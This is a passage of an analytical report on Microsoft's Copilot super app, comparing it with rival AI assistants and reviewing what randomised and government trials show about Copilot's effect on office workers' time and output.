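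OpenAI had hoped ChatGPT would reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it got there only in July 2026. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) attributed the delay to competition from Google and Anthropic. The number of people who chat with Claude matters less for Microsoft than this suggests, because Claude competes with Copilot mainly for office work and programming, where a few million paying users can be worth more than a hundred million free ones.

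Microsoft was well ahead of OpenAI in paying business users at the start of the year. OpenAI reported more than 9 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Judging from its later announcements, Microsoft had about 15 to 20 million paid Copilot seats at the time. Copilot's reputation for lagging far behind its competitors is accurate for the consumer chatbot but not, by this measure, for the workplace product.

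OpenAI has far more paying customers overall. In early December it said it had over 100 million, about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users. In February most of its subscribers were individuals, who had presumably chosen ChatGPT for themselves, whereas most people with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence have it because their employer bought it.

### The rival apps

Other AI companies were also combining their assistants. In May, Herrera described OpenAI's plan to merge ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its web browser. OpenAI unveiled its super app in July, two months before Microsoft unveiled its own. The Decoder also reported in July that Anthropic was working on something similar around Claude Code.

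| App | What it brings together | Main users | Information it can use | Models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Chat, Cowork and Office, with Code and Autopilot still in testing | Office workers | An organisation's Microsoft 365 data, through Work IQ | OpenAI's, Anthropic's and some of Microsoft's | Cowork for whole tasks; Autopilot for goals lasting days or weeks |
| ChatGPT | Chat and coding, with a browser in the original plan | The public, businesses and programmers | Connected services, including Work IQ for business customers | OpenAI's | Codex for programming; personal agents, which OpenAI is expanding |
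| Claude | Chat, Cowork and coding | Office workers and programmers | Files on the user's computer and connected services, including Microsoft 365 | Anthropic's | Cowork for whole tasks; Claude Code for programming |
| Gemini | Chat, with links to Google's other products | The public, and businesses that use Google's office software | Gmail, Google Drive and other Google services | Google's | Agents, which Google is also bringing to Search |
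| Muse | Everyday errands through a personal agent | The public | The user's own affairs, such as bank statements | Meta's | A personal agent that each user creates |

The apps from OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest to Microsoft's. All three companies want one place where someone can ask a question, hand over a task or have software written. They also share a design problem, which is that people may not know whether a request is a question or a task. Microsoft's solution is a card in Chat that suggests Cowork. OpenAI was merging its Chat and Work functions in November, according to the headline of the interview with Fry.

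Copilot differs most clearly from its competitors in offering models from more than one company. If Dana thinks Claude writes better slides and an OpenAI model does better research, she can use both without leaving Copilot, whereas ChatGPT and Claude each offer only their own maker's models. But Microsoft depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for these models, and both also compete with it. They can improve their apps and models together, while Microsoft has to fit its app around models they designed. The most obvious example is Copilot Cowork, which began with Anthropic's model and the software around it.

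Google, like Microsoft, already has an office suite. A company that keeps its email in Gmail and its documents in Google Drive has much the same reason to choose Gemini as a Microsoft 365 customer has to choose Copilot. Dana's employer would have to move years of email and files to get the same benefit from Gemini, so Google and Microsoft probably compete more for new customers than for existing ones.

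Muse is aimed at a different market. Herrera reported in September that it had seen early success with consumers, whose agents handle food orders, bank statements and similar chores. Microsoft had just withdrawn several consumer features to concentrate on work. People who get used to a personal agent at home may want one in the office too, which would help Autopilot if they choose a separate agent for work but not if they want to keep using the same one.

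Continuous agents are unlikely to remain a Microsoft speciality. OpenAI gave its December user figures at a press briefing about expanding its personal agents. At the time, most Copilot users still couldn't create an Autopilot.

### Does Office sell Copilot?

Microsoft's main commercial advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic is that 450 million people already use Microsoft 365. Their employers have a contract with Microsoft, have approved its security and keep their email and files in its cloud. These employers can add Copilot to their existing bill, while buying an assistant from another vendor may require a new contract, a legal review and a decision about whether to give outsiders access to company email.

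Some of the largest purchases fit this explanation. On the July call Nadella named NHS England (505,000 staff), EY (400,000), KPMG (276,000) and HSBC (200,000), along with ten organisations that had each bought at least 60,000 seats. These 14 customers will have nearly 2 million seats once they finish rolling Copilot out. In October he added Volkswagen, which plans to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees. Few start-ups could win a customer of that size without years of building trust.

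However, Microsoft had the same advantage from 2023 to the spring of 2026 and persuaded fewer than one in 20 customers to pay. Its consumer chatbot is a more direct test of whether putting an assistant in front of people makes them use it. Microsoft put Copilot into Windows, the Edge browser and Bing, where hundreds of millions of people were likely to see it, but most of those who wanted a chatbot still went to ChatGPT or Gemini.

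That lesson may not carry over fully to work. At home, switching to ChatGPT takes a minute and costs nothing. An employee who switches may lose access to the company's files or break its rules, so an employer's choice of assistant affects which one people use more than a button in Windows does. Yet OpenAI won 9 million paying business users without owning an office suite, and by the end of July it had more than 2 million business customers. Given how common Microsoft 365 is, many of these customers probably use it too and paid for ChatGPT even though Copilot was the more convenient purchase.

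Whether workers actually prefer ChatGPT or Claude is harder to establish, because a simple survey mixes up preference and access. Suppose 500 workers use AI, with invented numbers:

| Assistants available | Workers | Mainly use Copilot | Mainly use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Copilot only | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| **Total** | **500** | **160** | **340** |

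A headline could truthfully report that workers use ChatGPT twice as much as Copilot, even though those who can choose between them pick Copilot by 60 to 40. A survey could also mislead in Copilot's favor, for instance if it covers only large companies that have bought Copilot and blocked everything else. Only the third row tests the claim that workers prefer other assistants even where their employer provides Copilot. That result also depends on whether ChatGPT can read the company's files, since a worker may choose Copilot for its access while thinking ChatGPT is the better assistant.

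Microsoft's satisfaction scores for Copilot doubled over the three quarters to July and rose by nearly another 20% by October, so Copilot has probably improved a good deal. But Microsoft reported only how much the scores rose, and they may have started low. It also didn't report how the same people rate ChatGPT or Claude. Some unhappy users may have stopped using Copilot, which would raise the average.

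Microsoft is also weakening its own advantage in data by letting ChatGPT and Claude connect to Microsoft 365. If those connections work well, a company can keep its files with Microsoft while its employees use ChatGPT or Claude to ask questions about them. Permissions, audit records and Agent 365 would still favour Microsoft, but these matter more to administrators than to the people who use the assistant.

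Microsoft has reason to allow this because it also earns money from its rivals. Herrera reported from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has committed to spending at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity between November 2026 and May 2033. Nadella also said that Codex, Claude Code and Muse were adopting Execution Containers, a Microsoft system that limits what agents can do on Windows and other platforms. If Dana uses Claude instead of Copilot, Microsoft may lose a licence but still be paid for the computing.

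On this evidence, Office is a much better explanation for why companies buy Copilot than for why employees would use it. Companies can buy it easily from Microsoft, a supplier they trust. Daily use depends on whether Copilot does the job better than the other tools available to employees.

### What more seats would show

The autumn results contain almost no evidence about the super app because they cover July to September, and Microsoft unveiled the app five days before that period ended. The next results, due in late January 2027, will cover about six weeks in which Home was generally available.

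Suppose Microsoft then announces 40 million seats. It would be tempting to credit the new app with the 10 million added since July, but Microsoft added as many between April and June, when the app didn't exist. Several other things have also changed:

- **Bundles.** The E7 suite combines Copilot with Agent 365, Microsoft's identity products and E5, its older premium plan for large organisations. Customers bought millions of E7 seats in its first two months. Some may have wanted the security and agent controls most and received Copilot as part of the package.
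- **Discounts.** The small-business price includes a promotion that ends on 31 December, so some firms will buy in December that would otherwise have waited until spring.
- **Models.** Copilot gained new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September and again in November. Better answers could attract customers even if chat, Cowork and Office were still in separate apps.
- **Sales.** In July Microsoft launched a company with 6,000 experts who help customers adopt AI, and it has been changing how it sells Microsoft 365. Hood blamed weak sales of older plans partly on execution, so sales staff can evidently move the figures in either direction.

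Large contracts take time to show up in the seat count. Volkswagen announced its plan to equip 330,000 people with Copilot less than a month after the unveiling. Companies rarely make decisions of that size so quickly, so this one was probably well under way while Copilot was still several apps. Customers who are impressed by Home this winter may likewise not appear in the seat count until late 2027.

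Seat growth could slow even if unification succeeds, because companies that have already licensed most of their staff have few seats left to buy, and others may buy credits for Cowork instead.

Microsoft could get a much better answer from its own usage records. It releases features in stages, so it could compare organisations that get the new app early with those that get it later. Suppose both groups start with 30 daily users per 100 licences, and after two months the early group has 39 and the group still waiting has 36. Prices and models changed for everyone, so those changes probably explain the 6 users that each group gained, and the app probably explains the early group's other 3. The comparison would be less reliable if the early group had also trained its staff, which keen customers tend to do.

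Since the new app was meant to save people from switching between apps, Microsoft could also count how many people who previously used only Chat now use Cowork or edit documents in the same window. Some would do so only because Copilot suggested it, so it would be more interesting to count how many do it again a month later.

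## What trials show about Copilot's effect on work

Measuring whether Copilot helps people requires comparing them with similar people who don't have it, because people can use it every day without getting more done. Measuring whether the super app adds anything would require comparing it with the old tools. The main trials cover only Copilot's general usefulness, and they tested versions from 2023 and 2024, which could draft, summarise and answer questions but couldn't take over a whole task as Cowork does.

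### The main trials

The most rigorous trial is a randomised experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes it. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft's research division and the fourth at Harvard Business School.

Governments ran the other large trials. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 12 British public bodies. One of them, the Department for Business and Trade, published its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The Australian Treasury's own evaluators wrote *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025).

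| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison group | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 workers, half of them given Copilot at random | Up to 24 weeks, 2023–24 | Colleagues without a licence | Software logs | 1.3 hours a week less on email |
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 licence holders, 7,115 survey replies | 3 months, late 2024 | None | Users' estimates | 26 minutes a day saved |
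| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licence holders, 300 usable diaries | 3 months, late 2024 | A few colleagues, for test tasks only | Users' estimates and observed tasks | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task |
| Australian Treasury | 218 volunteers | 14 weeks, mid-2024 | None | Surveys and focus groups | 49% of users said they worked faster; 80% of managers saw no effect on timeliness |

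### Less email, but just as many meetings

Dillon and colleagues compared workers who got a Copilot licence with others at the same firm who didn't, and compared both groups with their own habits before the trial. A busy month at the firm would affect both groups, so it shouldn't distort the result. Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A licence cut this by 1.3 hours, although people replied to about as many conversations as before. Workers with a licence also gained 1.4 hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email.

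The paper gives more prominence to a larger figure, 3.6 hours, which applies to people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The researchers calculated it by crediting the whole effect of the licences to these regular users. The two figures imply that about 36 of every 100 licences produced a regular user, since 1.3 divided by 0.36 is 3.6. If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 is too high because it includes their savings. The 1.3-hour figure is the right one for an employer considering licences for everybody.

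The measured time saving also depends on how the software counts time. An earlier paper on the same experiment, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues' *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered over 6,000 workers at 56 firms and found that people who used Copilot spent only half an hour less a week reading email. The later paper measures email time in sessions that include gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The logs may also miss some reading. If a worker asks Copilot in another app to summarise a long thread, she opens fewer emails, but the time she spends on the summary may not count as email.

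Participants used Copilot most often in Teams, yet spent as long in meetings as before. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* reported that meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose at just as many. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own, but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Having more made no significant difference, but even in the better-equipped half of the sample, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about companies that give Copilot to most of their staff.

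Regular users finished documents they wrote with others about three days (25%) sooner, but were no faster with documents they wrote alone. They did not complete significantly more documents overall.

One in ten licence holders never opened Copilot, and the average holder used it in 41% of the weeks. The average was 6.3% at one firm and 75% at another. People's employer predicted their use better than their earlier work habits did, so training or management may matter a good deal, though the researchers couldn't observe either.

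### Estimates of time saved

The British figure of 26 minutes a day comes from a survey in which users chose a range for the time they saved on an average day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes and averaged the results. It calculated that users could save 13 working days a year at this rate. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving.

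The Department for Business and Trade asked staff for more detail. For one week, they recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department then corrected for extra work that Copilot had led to. For example, an employee who spends 20 minutes making an image that would have taken two hours by hand appears to save an hour and 40 minutes, but the department counts 20 minutes lost if the employee never uses the image or made it only because Copilot was available.

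With the correction, the average saving per task fell from 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour for images, and from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis, but only from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting documents. The method can somewhat understate Copilot's benefit, because a task that someone would not otherwise have done may still be worth doing. But without it, every unnecessary image would count as a large saving.

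It also helps explain why the British reports differ on particular tasks. Users in the wider trial estimated that they saved 19 minutes on presentations and 9 on scheduling meetings. After its corrections, the department found no saving on presentations and a loss of 0.6 hours on scheduling, though it had only 14 scheduling cases.

Even so, the corrected diaries suggest a saving close to the wider trial's 26 minutes a day. Multiplying the average time saved on each task by the number of times people recorded it gives roughly 600 hours for 300 people in a week, or about 24 minutes each per working day. This is only weak confirmation, because the department took part in the wider trial and the two groups of staff overlap. Both figures also depend on people guessing how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

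People can overestimate or underestimate how much time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews two trials with programmers. In one, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects and predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. The tasks took about 56% longer than they predicted, or roughly 19% longer than without AI. In the other, programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. Office workers may judge their time better or worse than programmers do, so it is unclear whether 26 minutes is too high or too low.

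### Who takes part and who replies

The Treasury's participants had all volunteered, so many were probably keen on AI already. The evaluators also suspected that people who found Copilot unhelpful were less likely to answer the surveys. Both problems would make Copilot look better than it was.

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff. This made the participants more typical of the department, but it didn't create a comparison group, because everyone in the diary study had Copilot. Only 18% of the diaries came from the randomly chosen staff. These staff were about as satisfied as the volunteers, which suggests that the volunteers' enthusiasm didn't distort the satisfaction scores much.

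Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) didn't assign its licences at random either, so it statistically adjusted its results for people's jobs, backgrounds and keenness on AI. Such an adjustment can remove only the differences that the evaluators measured. If people with licences also happened to have more helpful managers, the evaluators would mistake the managers' effect for Copilot's.

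Random assignment deals with this much better, but it doesn't make the participants typical. The firms in Microsoft's experiment wanted to be early adopters and chose which workers could enter the draw. The comparison is still fair, but the effect could differ for people who never wanted Copilot.

### Speed against quality

Microsoft's experiment recorded how long people worked but not what they wrote. In a small test that covered both, the Department for Business and Trade watched six people with Copilot and five without it do short tasks. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

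| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

There were so few participants that one unusually good Excel user could change the bottom row. But the slides show why time alone can be a misleading measure, since Copilot saved nearly eight minutes and its users could easily have needed longer than that to correct the mistakes. Microsoft has since replaced the models several times, so the results for slides and Excel may well be out of date.

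According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, security analyses flagged problems in 32.8% of the Python snippets that GitHub Copilot wrote and 24.5% of its JavaScript snippets. Finding and fixing these flaws uses up some of the time the tool saves.

Users also tend to see larger benefits than their managers do. At the Treasury, 57% of users thought Copilot had improved what they produced, while 65% of managers saw no effect on the quality of their team's work. Managers may miss small improvements, particularly in documents that several people revise, but they are also less likely to think work is better because it was more pleasant to do. The British department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, but it collected little data on this because measuring productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation.

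Some groups benefit more than the averages suggest. Staff with dyslexia, ADHD or hearing loss described large benefits in the British trials, and the Treasury also found that Copilot helped neurodivergent staff. One person who is hard of hearing could relax in meetings because Copilot would record anything they missed, a benefit that time savings don't measure.

### Studies from 2026

*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) tracked what administrative and scientific staff thought of Microsoft 365 Copilot over time. The administrative staff consistently found it more useful than the scientific staff did. The study did not measure how much either group produced. Both the study and the British department's interviews suggest that Copilot suits structured work with text better than work that depends on context, such as drafting legal advice.

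*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested whether it helps to tell people how to work with Copilot. Pairs of employees had to write a plan for adopting AI. Some pairs had to discuss it first and then draft it together with Copilot, while the others could use Copilot however they liked. The 71 pairs with instructions scored 10.68 on average, and the 93 pairs without them scored 15.63. The pairs with instructions were also much less likely to produce a document at all. Part of the gap might be due to time of day, since the pairs with instructions seem to have worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning. All the pairs had Copilot, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without it. It does suggest that telling teams how to use Copilot won't reliably produce the coordinated benefits that were missing from Microsoft's experiment.

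Neither study tested Cowork or Autopilot, and the older trials can't substitute for such a test. An agent may save hours where a drafting assistant saves minutes, but it also leaves its user with more work to check and less knowledge of how that work was done.

### What a licence is worth

To an employer, the monthly value of a licence is roughly:

value = (m ÷ 60) × d × w × u

Here m is the minutes saved per working day, d is the working days in a month, w is the hourly cost of the employee's time, and u is the share of the saved time that goes into work of equal value. The table assumes 20 working days and $40 an hour, and its results can be compared with the $30 licence.

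| Estimate of time saved | Hours a month | Value if all of it is used well | If half is | If a tenth is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes a day (British survey) | 8.7 | $347 | $173 | $35 |
| 1.3 hours a week (email logs, all licence holders) | 5.2 | $208 | $104 | $21 |
| Half an hour a week (earlier email figure, Copilot users) | 2 | $80 | $40 | $8 |

If employees use all the saved time well, the licence pays for itself even on the lowest estimate. At these prices, saving 45 minutes a month, or about 11 minutes a week, covers the fee. The Australian Treasury calculated that a mid-level official would need to save 13 minutes a week. If only a tenth of the saved time is useful to the employer, the savings in two of the three estimates are worth less than the fee.

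The result therefore depends mainly on u, which none of the trials measured. The Government Digital Service couldn't identify how people had spent the time they saved. In the Department for Business and Trade's interviews, some people said they had used it for more strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may be good for the employee, but it doesn't add to the department's output.

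Workers can also spend the time they save on new work. Laura Counts of the University of California, Berkeley's business school interviewed a researcher who had conducted more than 40 interviews with workers about how AI had changed their jobs. The workers had taken on tasks that other people used to do or that nobody would have attempted, and had started working during what used to be breaks. Some of this extra work is presumably valuable, but an employee can be busier and feel more productive while adding little that the employer needs. Dillon and colleagues also cite research from Denmark that found the spread of chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours.

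The formula leaves out the time spent learning to use Copilot and Cowork's additional charges. In the British department, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it. At $40 an hour, those two hours cost $80, nearly as much as three months of the licence. A Cowork task that costs $5 in credits has to save seven and a half minutes, after subtracting the time spent checking the result, to be worth running.

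### Does one app help further?

Microsoft's case for the super app is that people lose time and concentration by moving between tools. Psychologists have long found in laboratory experiments that people are slower and make more mistakes just after they switch tasks. In simple exercises the delay is usually a fraction of a second per switch, but picking up a complicated piece of work again can take much longer.

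These findings apply only partly to a merged app, because the experiments concern switching between tasks, and merging apps mostly removes switching between windows. When Dana turns from a hotel's complaint to a price list, she has to think about something new even if both are in the same app. She may save the time it takes to find the right tool and explain the background again. If she moved between Copilot tools ten times a day and lost 15 seconds each time, merging them would save her two and a half minutes a day. That is about a tenth of the saving that British users reported from having Copilot at all. Larger gains would have to come from something else, such as people discovering Cowork because it is in the same box as Chat.

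The government trials provide some evidence that separate tools put people off. One Treasury participant found it "overwhelming" to have a Copilot in every app, because each needed a different approach. Others complained that Copilot couldn't work across Word, Outlook and PowerPoint at once, which the evaluators thought was probably due to the Treasury's security settings. In the British department, people confused Microsoft 365 Copilot with Copilot Chat, and many who were unsure of the rules used Copilot less than they could have.

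But there is also evidence that people like having Copilot inside the programs they already use. In the cross-government trial, about a third of survey respondents used it daily in Teams and a similar share in Outlook, while more than 55% never used Business Chat, where they could ask questions outside those programs. At the Department for Business and Trade, 10–15% of licence holders used Copilot in Word, Teams or Outlook on a given day, compared with 6–10% for the separate Copilot app. The app can do much more now, but someone who spends the day in Outlook may still find it easier to click a button there than to open another app.

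All these trials took place before the super app existed, so none compares it with the separate tools. Microsoft unveiled the app ten weeks ago, and all four main trials lasted longer than that, so no comparable trial of it can have finished yet.

A useful trial would randomly assign people to use either the merged app or separate apps, with the same models, permissions and features. Both groups would do the same ordinary jobs, such as preparing for a customer meeting, and the researchers would measure mistakes and time taken, including time spent on corrections.
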